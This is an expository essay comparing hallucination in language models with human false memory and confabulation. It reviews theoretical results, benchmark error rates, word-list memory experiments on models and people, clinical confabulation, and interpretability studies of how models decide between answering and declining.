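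These results show that common tests favour guessing, but not how much of the guessing in today's models comes from developers' efforts to do well on such tests. To find out, someone would have to train two models that differ only in whether their grading favours guessing.

### Tests and refinements

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship between singletons and errors by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They began with simple programs that chose each word or name using only the one before it, and trained them on 10,000 film records listing actors, director, genre and year. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100 percent, the share of generated records that were false rose in a roughly straight line from about 0 to about 50 percent. At the top of that range, a perfectly calibrated program would have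 had to reach nearly 100 percent. These programs became less well calibrated as singletons became more common, so the theorem's minimum error rate was lower for them.

Miao and Kearns then made calibration worse on purpose. They trained a small language model, T5-small, on made-up biographies in which about 28 percent of the facts were singletons. Late in training, they repeated 5 percent of the biographies ten times. The model's false statements fell by about 40 percent, although its accuracy on direct questions about the people barely changed. The researchers suggest that the repetition made the model more likely to write about people it had learned well. If so, the repetition wouldn't help someone who asked about a person the model had learned less well.

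The effect also depended on the model's design. In two versions of GPT-2, which is closer in design to today's chatbots, repeating examples late in training made hallucination worse, and repeating them early reduced it by only 8 to 10 percent. The theorem sets a minimum for every design, but how far a model is above it depends on the model's design and training. All these models are small and several years old, and the biographies followed a few fixed templates.

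Das and Srivastava's *Innovation* (2026) shows that a model can't escape hallucination simply by being badly calibrated. They define innovation as the total probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. If all the training data are true, a model can't hallucinate without innovating. They prove that a model that innovates will also very likely hallucinate. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model makes new statements 10 percent of the time, and that one unseen statement in a thousand is true. Nearly all of that 10 percent will be false, whether or not the model is calibrated. More training data won't solve the problem as long as the model keeps making new statements.

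The proof assumes that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but not for statements that follow a pattern. Someone who has learned to add can say that 17 + 38 = 55 without having read it anywhere. The framework also counts a statement as a fact only if the source of the training data might have stated it, so a true discovery could count as a hallucination. The result is therefore narrower than its wording suggests. It supports the conclusion that a system will usually be wrong when it makes new claims about arbitrary facts without evidence.

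### How often current models make things up

In late 2026, models differ greatly in how often they give a wrong answer rather than a partial one or none. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests models on difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right, including those it answered only partly or declined to answer. The rate was 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon.

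The test also gives a net score, which rises with right answers, falls with wrong ones and doesn't penalise abstaining. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most right answers, 68 percent, but its net score was 46, against 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its scale suggests, Claude Fable 5.1 was wrong on about 22 percent of all questions, while Gemini 4 Carbon was right on about 59 percent and wrong on about 5 percent. The model with more right answers also gave more wrong ones, as with o4-mini and GPT-5-mini.

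An earlier version of the ranking shows even more clearly that knowing and abstaining are separate skills. The lowest hallucination rate Artificial Analysis reported then was 1 percent, for a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B. Even a model that can answer few questions can achieve such a rate by declining nearly all the others.

When Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, even the best models had net scores only slightly above zero, meaning they gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones. The best score has since risen to 54, even though the current version leaves out questions that had become too easy. The questions are still unusually hard, so these percentages don't measure how often a model makes things up in everyday use.

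### Does the theorem cover people?

The theorems apply to anything that learns arbitrary facts from a limited sample and then makes statements of that kind at about the same rate as its source, whether or not it has neurons, weights or words. A table of word counts would qualify, and so would a brain that worked this way. Since the account is about the task, it predicts similar errors in systems with quite different procedures and parts.

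This makes Hinton's comparison less convincing. If almost any system that faced this problem would make things up, we learn very little about mechanism from finding that both people and models do. The information needed to answer correctly is missing for an unknown birthday, as it is in the photograph that is too dark for anyone to make out the cat. The theorem also gives little support to Marcus, who blames hallucinations on the process of reconstructing likely words. A learner with a perfect record of everything it had read would get just as many unseen birthdays wrong if it had to answer as often as its source does.

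People usually don't have to make things up. If you ask someone for a stranger's birthday, they will probably say they don't know. They don't produce dates at the rate at which they have heard other people give them, so in the theorem's terms they have a large δ, and the minimum error rate no longer applies. They can also look up the date or ask a friend. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone who made up birthdays would soon be embarrassed. They say that people learn to admit uncertainty in "the school of hard knocks", while models are always taking a test. This seems right, though they don't measure how often people guess in exams or in daily life.

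Post-training also takes chatbots outside the theorem, which strictly covers only pretrained models. Gemini 4 Carbon usually doesn't give a wrong answer when it lacks the right one, and many models can search the web. People come closest to the situation of a pretrained model when they can't realistically abstain, for example in an exam that doesn't penalize wrong answers or when a lawyer insists on an answer.

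The comparison with students is about incentives, not how a mind or a model works. On ten true-or-false questions, a student who doesn't know the answers will get five points on average by tossing a coin for each, and none by leaving them all blank. The grading rewards guessing even when the guesses come from a coin, which has no beliefs or memory.

Bluffing also differs from confabulation, the human error Hinton has in mind, because a student who bluffs knows she is guessing, whereas someone who confabulates believes what he says. Researchers have to study a model's internal workings to learn whether anything in them marks the difference between knowing and guessing.

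John Dean's testimony fits neither part of the explanation. He wasn't filling in facts he had never come across, mistakes under oath had serious consequences, and he could have said he didn't remember.

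## Do language models make the errors of human memory?

John Dean's mistakes arose at some point between the meetings he attended and his testimony about them. Psychologists can produce similar errors in a laboratory, and since 2025 several teams have given the same tests to language models. The results seem to conflict, and they are easy to misread because nearly all of these tests put the material in the model's context, whereas models produce made-up birthdays and dissertation titles from their weights.

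### How people misremember

In a 1932 book, the psychologist Frederic Bartlett described how English readers retold a Native American story after intervals ranging from minutes to years. Their versions grew shorter and more conventional. Canoes became boats, and a seal hunt became a fishing trip. Bartlett concluded that people keep an outline and a few striking details, and build the rest from what they expect. Psychologists call this reconstructive memory, and Hinton relies on this view of remembering.

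Ulric Neisser's 1981 study compared Dean's testimony with transcripts of two of the meetings. Dean recalled that President Nixon had opened one of them by asking him to sit down and praising his work. In the transcript, Nixon does neither at that point. But Dean was right that Nixon knew about the cover-up and was pleased with how it was going. Neisser thought Dean had merged many similar occasions, so what felt like a memory of one meeting reflected what those occasions had in common.

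*Representation of shared surface information and false memory* summarises fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people store two traces of an experience in parallel. A verbatim trace keeps surface details, such as the exact words, while a gist trace keeps the meaning. Someone who has lost the verbatim trace can still answer from the gist, but may then accept false details that fit the meaning.

People also have to work out where a memory came from, which psychologists call source monitoring. The witness who reports broken glass may be remembering a question about glass rather than the road. Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye proposed in 1981 that we judge a memory's source by its qualities. Memories of events we witnessed usually contain more sights and sounds, while memories of events we imagined contain more traces of the effort of imagining them. An imagined detail that came to mind vividly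 and without effort is therefore easy to mistake for a real one.

### The missing word

In the DRM task, a researcher reads people a list of words, such as bed, rest, awake, tired, dream, wake, snooze, blanket, doze, slumber, snore, nap, peace, yawn, drowsy. A few minutes later, the researcher asks whether "sleep" was on the list. Many people say yes, although it wasn't. Every word on a list is associated with one absent word, called the critical word, which here is "sleep". The task is named after James Deese, who devised it in 1959, and Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott, who revived it in 1995.

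In Roediger and McDermott's first experiment, students heard lists of 12 words and wrote down all the words they could remember. They wrote down the critical word, which wasn't on the list, 40 percent of the time. In a second experiment, with lists of 15 words, the figure was 55 percent. These students also took a recognition test, in which they said whether particular words had been on the lists. If they had done arithmetic after hearing a list, they accepted 72 percent of the critical words and 65 percent of the words they had heard. They accepted only 11 percent of ordinary words from lists they hadn't heard. They said they actually remembered hearing about half of the critical words they accepted.

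People make this error even after being told to avoid it, according to *Towards a unified theory of false memory for similar episodes*. In *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested 36 lists and found that some caused the error far more often than others.

*Feelings of Contrast at Test Reduce False Memory in the Deese/Roediger-McDermott Paradigm* describes two main explanations. In fuzzy-trace theory, people accept "sleep" because it matches the gist of the list. In the activation-monitoring account, the list brings "sleep" to mind, and people fail to notice that the word came from their own thoughts. In both theories, one process creates the error and another can catch it.

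### Word lists in the context

De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, put twelve word lists in the first message of a conversation and then asked six models about 168 words, one at a time. They repeated the test with 30 differently worded or formatted prompts. The three larger models, with 27 to 72 billion weights, correctly rejected at least 98.9 percent of the critical words. People reject only about 30 percent of the critical words for these lists.

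Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, reported that language models, like people, are susceptible to false memories. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the 120 words of eight lists. It accepted every word that had been on the lists, 11.4 percent of the unseen critical words and 5.3 percent of other unseen words. Two smaller models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, rejected every critical word.

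In *The Price of Meaning*, Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B about the critical words for 24 published lists, and it accepted none of them.

| Who took the test | Critical words accepted | Other unseen words accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Students in 1995, after arithmetic | 72% | 11% |
| Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 72B | 0 to 1.1% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20.2% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 0% |
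| Qwen2 7B | 31.7% | 32.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.4% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | not reported |

The disagreement between the studies is more about what counts as human-like than about the facts. Cao and colleagues looked at the direction of the effect, and GPT-4.1 did accept critical words about twice as often as other unseen words. De Langis and colleagues looked at its size. With eight lists, accepting 11.4 percent of critical words means accepting about one per test, whereas the students of 1995 would have accepted five or six. Calling both results the same effect is misleading.

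Qwen2 7B accepted more critical words than any other model, but the last column of the table shows that it accepted unrelated words just as often, so it was just prone to say yes. Gemma 2 9B is a better example of the human error, because it accepted a fifth of the critical words and none of the unrelated ones.

Rewording a prompt can also change the results. Across their five psychological tests, de Langis and colleagues found that it sometimes reversed which of two models did better, even when the difference was at least ten percentage points. Cao and colleagues ran each test only once on the two smaller models. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *COGGYM*, a collection of 258 experiments on commonsense reasoning, warn that turning an experiment into a prompt can introduce errors into comparisons between people and models.

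All three teams used published lists, and "sleep" is the standard example in psychology textbooks. A model might have learned from them that "sleep" is the trick answer, which would make its memory look better than it is. It might also have learned to associate "sleep" with the other words so strongly that it accepts the word more often. We can't tell from these results whether either happened.

### Taking away the exact record

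The students could not go back to the words they had heard, but a model has the list in its context. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison possible. Most language models keep a separate set of numbers for every token in the context and search these when they produce an answer, a process called attention. Hybrid models also have a recurrent state, a fixed-size block of numbers that they update with each new token. The block stays the same size however long the list is, so it works more like a summary.

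The researchers let hybrid models read a list and then deleted either the token record or the summary before asking about the critical word.

| Model | Critical words accepted with both | With the summary only | Unrelated words accepted with the summary only | Critical words accepted with the token record only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0% | 87% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0% | 89% | 1% | 1% |
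| Qwen3.5-27B | 0% | 29% | 1% | 29% |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 0% | 45% | 0% | 5% |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 0% | 99% | 18% | 60% |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 0% | 72% | 0% | 32% |

When given only a summary, most of these models made the same error as people, roughly as often as people do, and rarely accepted unrelated words. Exposure to the published lists can't explain the change, because the models' weights were the same in every condition.

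The models also made another error of human memory. After reading a list that included "sunflower" and "moonlight", they sometimes accepted "sunlight" as a word from the list, much as Chittka's bumblebees chose a flower that combined the features of two others. With only the summary, Qwen3.5-4B accepted 32 percent of such words. When only one part had been on the list, it accepted 18 or 5 percent, depending on which part.

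Deleting half of a model's memory puts it in a condition that did not occur in training, so some of its errors may come from the deletion. This would help explain why Falcon-H1-7B accepted more than half of the critical words and more than half of the unrelated words when it had only the token record. Afendulev and colleagues addressed this problem in another experiment by combining the token record of one text with the summary of another, so that neither was missing. But that experiment tested facts and the language of the reply, not word lists.

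Even so, this is the best evidence on why models usually pass the DRM task. They pass because they can consult an exact record of the list, which people who have heard a list don't have. When the models can't consult a record, several of them fail as people do. The result makes the human error seem less peculiar to brains, but it doesn't show that human memory works like a recurrent state.

In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tests to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models scored close to the maximum on all ten. For example, every model could repeat 20 digits, while people managed 6.88 on average. Telling the models to imitate a person with a limited memory usually made little difference. The researchers then let each model write only four short notes while it read the material, and see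 only those notes when it answered. This brought the models' scores closer to people's, but the models did not always forget the same things as people did.

### When models misread their own context

An exact record helps only if the model finds the right place in it. In an n-back test, people watch a series of letters and say whether each one matches the letter a fixed number of steps earlier. If that number is two, the last letter of K, T, K is a match. The last letter of K, T, R, K is easy to mistake for a match because the other K is three steps back. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026) reports that 15 fairly small models typically wrongly accepted 79 percent of such near misses, but only 4 percent of other non-matching letters. People's errors also cluster on near misses.

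This is a much closer match than the DRM results, but it has at least two possible explanations: a model may look up the wrong letter, or look up the right one and misread it. The error also depends on the models and the set-up, since the nine models that Wang and colleagues tested scored almost perfectly on a version with one to three steps.

Cao and colleagues found another human-like error in a test with invented labels, which GPT-4.1 can't have seen in training. They linked each object to between one and 20 locations and asked whether particular pairs had been in the list. GPT-4.1 accepted at least 97 percent of the true pairs, whether each label had one link or 20. But it also accepted 17 percent of the false pairs made from familiar labels when each label had one link, and 53 percent when each had 20. In a 1983 experiment, people's errors on such false pairs rose from 9 percent with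 one link to 22 percent with four.

Psychologists call this the fan effect and explain it in more than one way. In some theories, a label's links weaken as their number grows, so people should also find it harder to recognise true pairs. In others, a pair seems familiar if its parts have appeared often, whether or not they appeared together. GPT-4.1's errors fit the second kind of theory better. Human results are mixed, because people in another experiment recognised fewer true pairs as the links increased. Cao and colleagues don't claim that people and language models share the mechanism.

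The test was also far larger than a person could take. GPT-4.1 had 980 true pairs in its context and answered 1,960 questions in a single conversation, and its error rate on false pairs rose from 13 to 65 percent as the conversation went on. Unlike people, who forget what they read earlier, GPT-4.1 still had everything it had read in its context. *When Context Changes* (2026), which compares models' errors in tracking changing facts with interference in human memory, points out the same difference.

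Language models resemble people less in source monitoring. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested six models on word pairs taken from DRM lists. The model either read both words and repeated the second, or read one word and supplied the second itself. It then had to say where the second word had come from. When asked immediately, the models correctly identified the source of all the words they had supplied. When asked after a block of pairs, without feedback, they correctly identified the source of only 38 percent of their own words and 76 percent of the words they had been given.

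People also tend to mistake words they imagined for words they saw. Ranjan and colleagues take the result as support for Johnson and Raye's theory, in which memories of real events contain more sensory detail. But a model that reads text has no sights or sounds to go by. Most of the models could hardly tell their own words from the ones they were given and just answered "given" more often, which explains the result more simply. One version of Gemma 3 got all of its own words wrong in 376 of 400 runs. Llama 3.3 70B was the exception and could tell them apart fairly well.

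Closely related words encourage false memories in people, but they slightly reduced how often the models failed to copy the word they were given. The study also used its software's default context length. Such defaults can be short, so the beginning of the conversation may no longer have been in the context when the questions came, in which case the models were guessing rather than misremembering.

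### Recall from the weights

When DeepSeek-V3 made up birthdays for Adam Kalai, it was relying on its weights and had no list to check. A model that never wrongly accepts "sleep" as a word on a list may still invent a birthday, just as someone who copies telephone numbers perfectly from a directory may misremember her sister's. Conversely, we can infer little from GPT-4.1's trouble with 980 invented pairs about how well it knows capital cities. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) makes a similar distinction between competition among items in the context and the loss of older knowledge when further training changes the weights.

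Neither a model's context nor its weights correspond neatly to the memory that the DRM task tests in people. The students had to remember a particular event, the reading of the list, without a copy of the list. A model's context contains that copy, while its weights hold what it learned from a vast amount of text, usually without any usable record of which document a fact came from.

Barman and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of zero for both a model's weights and its context, but they put the word list into the prompt in both cases, so this did not test the weights. They did test the weights separately, by asking Qwen2.5-7B 14,267 factual questions from the PopQA collection. For each question, they counted the similar passages in a sample of Wikipedia. The model answered every question correctly when there were fewer than 50 such passages, but only 26 percent when there were 50 to 200,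 and 11 percent when there were more than 1,000.

They conclude that similar facts interfere with one another in the weights. This would resemble the errors of Dean, who seems to have merged similar meetings. But the questions may have differed in other ways. There are many minor politicians, so each has many near neighbours, but the training text also contains little about each of them. The model may therefore have failed because the fact was rare in its training text. The first group's perfect score is also so unlike the other scores that the group may have contained very few questions.

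The same team found that the model, like Dean, often gave an answer of the right type that was wrong in detail. This resemblance is weak evidence, because the question usually determines the type of answer. For example, when asked where a politician was born, even a system that picks places at random will name a place.

A closer equivalent of the DRM task would be to train a model on invented lists, clear its context and then ask it about the critical words. None of these teams did that. Miao and Kearns trained a small model on made-up biographies, which shows that such an experiment is practical. Without it, we know much less about the errors models make when recalling their training data than about those they make when reading text in their context.

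### Does storing by meaning make false memories inevitable?

Barman and colleagues, who declare a financial interest in the company Dynamis Labs, argue that the problem extends beyond any one system. Their example is a vector database, a search tool that turns each word or passage into a list of numbers called a vector. Words with related meanings get similar vectors. To decide whether a word was on a list of words, the database compares its vector with the stored ones and accepts the word if the similarity is above a threshold.

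The argument takes only a few lines. Suppose that each word x gets a score s(x), computed by multiplying each of its numbers by a fixed weight and adding the results. Suppose also that the vector of the critical word c is a weighted average of the vectors of the words on the list:

c = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₖxₖ,

where none of the weights aᵢ is negative and they add up to 1. Then its score is the same average of the other scores:

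s(c) = a₁s(x₁) + a₂s(x₂) + … + aₖs(xₖ).

An average can't be lower than the lowest number in it. If "bed" scores 0.80 and "dream" scores 0.90, a word halfway between them scores 0.85, so it passes any threshold that both "bed" and "dream" pass. If the critical word is only close to such an average, it still passes as long as the listed words exceed the threshold by a large enough margin.

The proof assumes that the system decides by this kind of score alone and that the critical word lies among the listed words. The database accepted 14 of the 24 critical words (58 percent), and a related system that stored words as a network of links accepted 5. The team reports that the theorem's conditions held for all 24 lists, but then the database should have accepted all 24 critical words. It presumably also rejected some of the listed words at the threshold they used, in which case the theorem makes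 no prediction.

The team compares the database's 58 percent with 55 percent in people, but the similarity is weaker evidence than it appears because the figures come from different kinds of test. The 55 percent is how often Roediger and McDermott's students wrote down the critical word unprompted. The database was given a recognition test, on which the students accepted at least 72 percent of critical words. The database's rate also depends on the threshold, and the researchers chose one at which it accepted no unrelated words, while the students accepted some. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Barman, Starenky and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same team, provides better support. It showed that the database accepted critical words more often than unrelated ones across a wide range of thresholds.

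They explain forgetting in a similar way. If new memories keep arriving, some will be close enough to an old one to be confused with it. The chance that the old memory survives is

R = e^(−μΛ),

where Λ is the expected number of new memories and μ is the chance that any one of them is too close. If μ is one in a thousand, the chance of survival is 37 percent after 1,000 new memories and below 1 percent after 5,000. This assumes that a single close neighbour is enough to block the old memory.

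Barman and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not cover systems that keep an exact record. They credit Qwen2.5-7B's perfect score to explicit reasoning on top of a vulnerable memory, and say people do worse because their source monitoring relies on the same blurred memories it is supposed to check. Their explanation for people is plausible, but the model only had to answer yes or no, and the hybrid models' results suggest that the token record matters more than any reasoning.

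A second argument is based on limited storage and doesn't depend on any assumption about scores. Suppose a memory has to store which 15 words, out of a vocabulary of 50,000, were on a list. Storing the exact set takes about 194 bits, or yes-or-no choices. Storing only a theme, chosen from 50,000 possible themes, takes about 16. A memory with room for 16 bits can record only that the list was about sleep. If 100 words fit that theme, it has to treat them all alike, so it must either accept the critical word or reject the whole list. With about 73 bits, it could store the theme and which 15 of the 100 words were on the list, and so avoid the error.

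This argument assumes that the memory is too small for the details, that the theme is more useful than a few scattered words, and that the system has to answer from what it kept. A recurrent state can meet these conditions, and so can a model's weights, which have to cover far more text than they could store word for word. The context doesn't, because it keeps every word.

Both arguments make Hinton's comparison more plausible because they show why very different systems might produce the same false memories. For the same reason, those false memories, like made-up birthdays, are poor evidence of a shared procedure. The argument from space describes only a task and a limit, so it would apply even to a clerk who writes one word on the lid of each box. The argument from similarity roughly describes a procedure but assumes that the system uses it, so we would need other evidence to show that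 people do.

Some of that evidence supports the opposite view. In *Questioning the Role of Forward Associative Strength in False Memories*, Beato and Arndt (2021) compared how readily list words make people think of the critical word with how readily the critical word makes people think of the list words. False recognition was strongly related to the first direction and unrelated to the second. The distance between two vectors is the same in both directions, so a memory that relied only on distance would not obviously produce this difference. The activation-monitoring account explains it, because in that account the error begins when the list brings the critical word to mind. None of the teams that tested language models checked whether the models' errors depend on direction in the same way.

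## What goes wrong inside a model and inside a brain when each makes something up?

A psychiatrist was in hospital after a blood vessel burst near the front of her brain. She repeatedly tried to leave, convinced that she still had patients to see, although she had retired. *Get real*, a study of how adolescents tell memories from current reality, uses her case as an example of what can happen after damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the brain just above the eyes.

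Word-list tests record only what people and models answer. To learn whether their errors arise in the same way, we also have to study what happens inside the brain and the model. This is easier with a model, because researchers can read and change any number in it, while neurologists mostly learn from brain injuries they had no control over.

### Confabulation after brain damage

Doctors first described confabulation in patients with Korsakoff's syndrome. Zhou, Fox and colleagues (2015), in *Artery of Percheron Infarction as an Unusual Cause of Korsakoff's Syndrome*, define the syndrome as a loss of memory and learning far worse than any other mental impairment the patient has, in someone who is otherwise alert. The usual cause is a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1) after years of heavy drinking and poor nutrition, though their patient had suffered a stroke. According to *Thiamine Deficiency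 Induced Neurochemical, Neuroanatomical, and Neuropsychological Alterations*, patients have trouble forming new memories and may also lose memories from the last 20 or 30 years, while older memories survive better.

Memory loss alone doesn't make people confabulate, since some patients who don't confabulate have amnesia as severe as those who do. The review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* links confabulation to damage in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, especially towards the back. Some patients with this damage act on their confabulations, for example by taking a train to a job they had when they were young. The review also suggests that Phineas Gage, a railway foreman who survived an iron rod through his frontal lobe in 1848, may have confabulated, because his mother said he told his nephews and nieces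 about adventures he had never had. This is weak evidence, since people without brain damage also make up stories for children.

Clinicians distinguish provoked confabulations, which patients produce in answer to a question, from spontaneous ones, which they produce unprompted (*Confabulations in Cases of Dementia*). The psychiatrist's confabulation was spontaneous. Healthy people sometimes produce provoked ones, according to *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*. A chatbot's made-up answers are nearly all provoked in this sense, because it normally writes only when someone asks it something.

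An old explanation is that patients fill gaps in their memory to avoid embarrassment. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* describes a test of this idea. Researchers asked patients questions that hardly anyone could answer, such as what they did on 13 March 1985 or who was president of Mexico in 1975. If the patients filled every gap, they would have made up answers, but they said they didn't know, just as healthy people do.

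Wishful thinking can't fully explain why patients confabulate. *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* mentions studies in which the false memories tended to be pleasant. But other patients have produced unpleasant ones.

### Failed checking or failed filtering?

The psychologists Morris Moscovitch and Asaf Gilboa think that confabulating patients fail to check what they retrieve from memory. Remembering often takes a search, which may turn up the wrong thing. Healthy people then have a quick feeling that a memory is right or wrong, and can also reason about whether it makes sense. On their account, brain damage disrupts this check, so patients accept whatever comes to mind. In line with this, *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* describes patients' strong "feeling of rightness" and their resistance when someone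 confronts them with the truth.

If the check covers everything people retrieve, its failure should affect more than memories of their own lives. Moscovitch and Brenda Melo reported in 1997 that confabulating patients also made up historical events. *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* describes a patient, AB, who confabulated about both her own past and general knowledge. She is not a typical case because she also had cancer, which her doctors thought had made her confabulation worse.

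Brain scans of healthy people provide some further support. In *Distinct roles for lateral and medial rostral prefrontal cortex in source monitoring*, volunteers had to say whether they had seen something or only imagined it. Those with less activity in a region near the one damaged in confabulating patients more often mistook imagined things for things they had seen. This is only a correlation, and the researchers say it is unclear what the region does.

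The neurologist Armin Schnider has a narrower explanation for patients who, like the psychiatrist, act on their confabulations. He thinks that healthy brains filter out memories that have no bearing on the present before we are aware of them, and that these patients have lost the filter. He tests this by showing people two series of pictures and asking them to say when a picture appears for the second time in a series. In the first series, any picture that seems familiar must be a repeat. The second series uses the same pictures, so they all seem familiar, and people must judge whether they have seen each one in *this* series. Patients who act on their confabulations make many more false alarms in the second series, while other patients with amnesia do not.

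Schnider's explanation fits the psychiatrist well but AB less well, because a false statement about general knowledge is not usually an old memory that has become irrelevant. However, *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* reports that patients who act on their confabulations do no worse on tests of planning and self-control than equally forgetful patients who don't confabulate. This is evidence against a general failure of control, but weaker evidence against Moscovitch and Gilboa's explanation, because such tests don't measure a quick feeling of rightness.

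The two accounts may well be right about different patients. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* itself accepts that a wish to fill gaps explains some provoked confabulations. So Marcus's point that the same error can have different causes applies even among people with brain damage, and anyone who claims that a model confabulates as patients do has to specify which patients.

### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

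Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for the difference between knowing and not knowing in Gemma 2, a small model from Google. At each layer, the model represents a token as a long list of numbers, x. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites this list as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b.

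Each d is a fixed pattern, called a feature, and each a is how active that feature is at the moment. Nearly all the a's are zero, and b is a constant. Researchers can guess what a feature stands for from the texts that activate it. They can then test what it does by adding more of it, which means replacing x with x + αd for some large number α, and letting the model continue.

The team asked Gemma about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. One feature was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones, for all four kinds of name. "12 Angry Men" activated the known-name feature, while the invented title "20 Angry Men" activated the unknown-name feature.

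Adding the unknown-name feature made the smaller version of Gemma decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and even a question about a famous basketball player. When the researchers removed this feature from the model's weights, the model declined far less often. Adding the known-name feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had declined to discuss before. On average, though, adding this feature reduced refusals only slightly.

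The features also affected how the model looked up facts. Some of its attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, fetch facts about a name. These heads drew less on an unknown name than on a known one, and adding the unknown-name feature made them draw less on a known name too.

Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the pretrained model, and the same features affected refusals in the chat version. Apparently, the model learned to distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones during pretraining, and post-training made use of that distinction.

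### Jordan, Batkin and Karpathy

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how features affect one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text, and it continued with "pickleball", the kind of guess the statistical account predicts. When they asked in a chat which sport he plays, the model answered with an apology that it couldn't find a record of him.

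The researchers explain the apology roughly as follows:

1. The format of a chat activates features for "can't answer", whatever the question is.
2. The name Michael Batkin activates features for unfamiliar names, which strengthen "can't answer".
3. The word "sport" activates other features that favour naming a sport.
4. "Can't answer" outweighs them, and the reply begins with an apology.

If the question is about Michael Jordan, his name activates features for known people and known answers. These suppress the features for "can't answer", and the model replies "Basketball".

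To test this explanation, the researchers strengthened the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, and the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened the same features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical".

The model also made this mistake without any interference. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he didn't write. His name had weakly activated some of the same known-answer features as Jordan's, although the model evidently couldn't name one of his papers. When the researchers weakened those features enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined without interference when they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher on their own team.

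On this explanation, the model made up an answer because the person's name was familiar, even though it lacked the particular fact. This is more informative than saying that models produce likely words, because it predicts where errors will occur. A model should invent more answers about the minor works of famous people than about people absent from its training data.

The evidence comes from a few examples in a model that is now old. The researchers had to change the features far beyond their normal levels to get interesting results, and they think they found only part of the mechanism. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan, although a similar change had made Gemma decline a question about a famous player.

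### From familiarity to a decision

A model can have an internal signal of whether a name is familiar without using it when answering. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) asked 12 models about 1,200 real Polish people and cities and 240 invented ones. In every family of models, the internal activity before the first word of the answer was enough to tell real names from invented ones. Yet only one model, Gemma-4-12B, regularly declined to answer. Qwen3-14B answered questions about obscure names confidently and almost always wrongly.

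The signal can also vary with how well known a name is. In Bielik-11B, a Polish model, it rose with the number of times people had looked up the name on Wikipedia (a correlation of 0.57). The share of correct answers rose too, from 6 percent for the least popular tenth of names to 68 percent for the most popular. In Gemma-4-12B the correlation was only 0.09, so the signal mostly separated real names from invented ones and barely tracked how well known a real name was.

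Brzezinka then pushed Gemma-4-12B's activity towards or away from familiarity. This could raise its refusals on well-known names from 24 to 100 percent, or cut those on unknown names from 73 percent to zero. The familiarity signal therefore has a strong effect in a model whose refusals depend on it.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the decision itself in ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Before choosing its first token, a model gives each possible token a score. The researchers subtracted the best score of any token that typically begins a refusal, such as "Unsure", from the best score of any other token:

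Δ = best score for answering − best score for declining.

A positive Δ means the model is about to answer. The sign of Δ predicted what the models did in 97.6 percent of cases. The models were given both answerable questions and questions with no good answer, for example because the accompanying text didn't contain one. On average, Δ was lower for the unanswerable questions, but it was still positive for 27 percent of them.

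Because Δ is approximately a sum of contributions from each part of the model, the team could identify the parts that mattered, typically about 5 percent of the total. Parts that pushed towards answering tended to be in earlier layers, while many of those that pushed towards declining were near the end and were often too weak to change the outcome. Strengthening them up to threefold reduced false answers to unanswerable questions from 30 to 20 percent, but raised needless refusals from 32 to 42 percent.

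Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models answer because the correction comes too late and is too weak. But when they removed the parts that favour answering, many more decisions changed from declining to answering than the other way round. So besides pushing the model towards an answer, these parts also seem to help it tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

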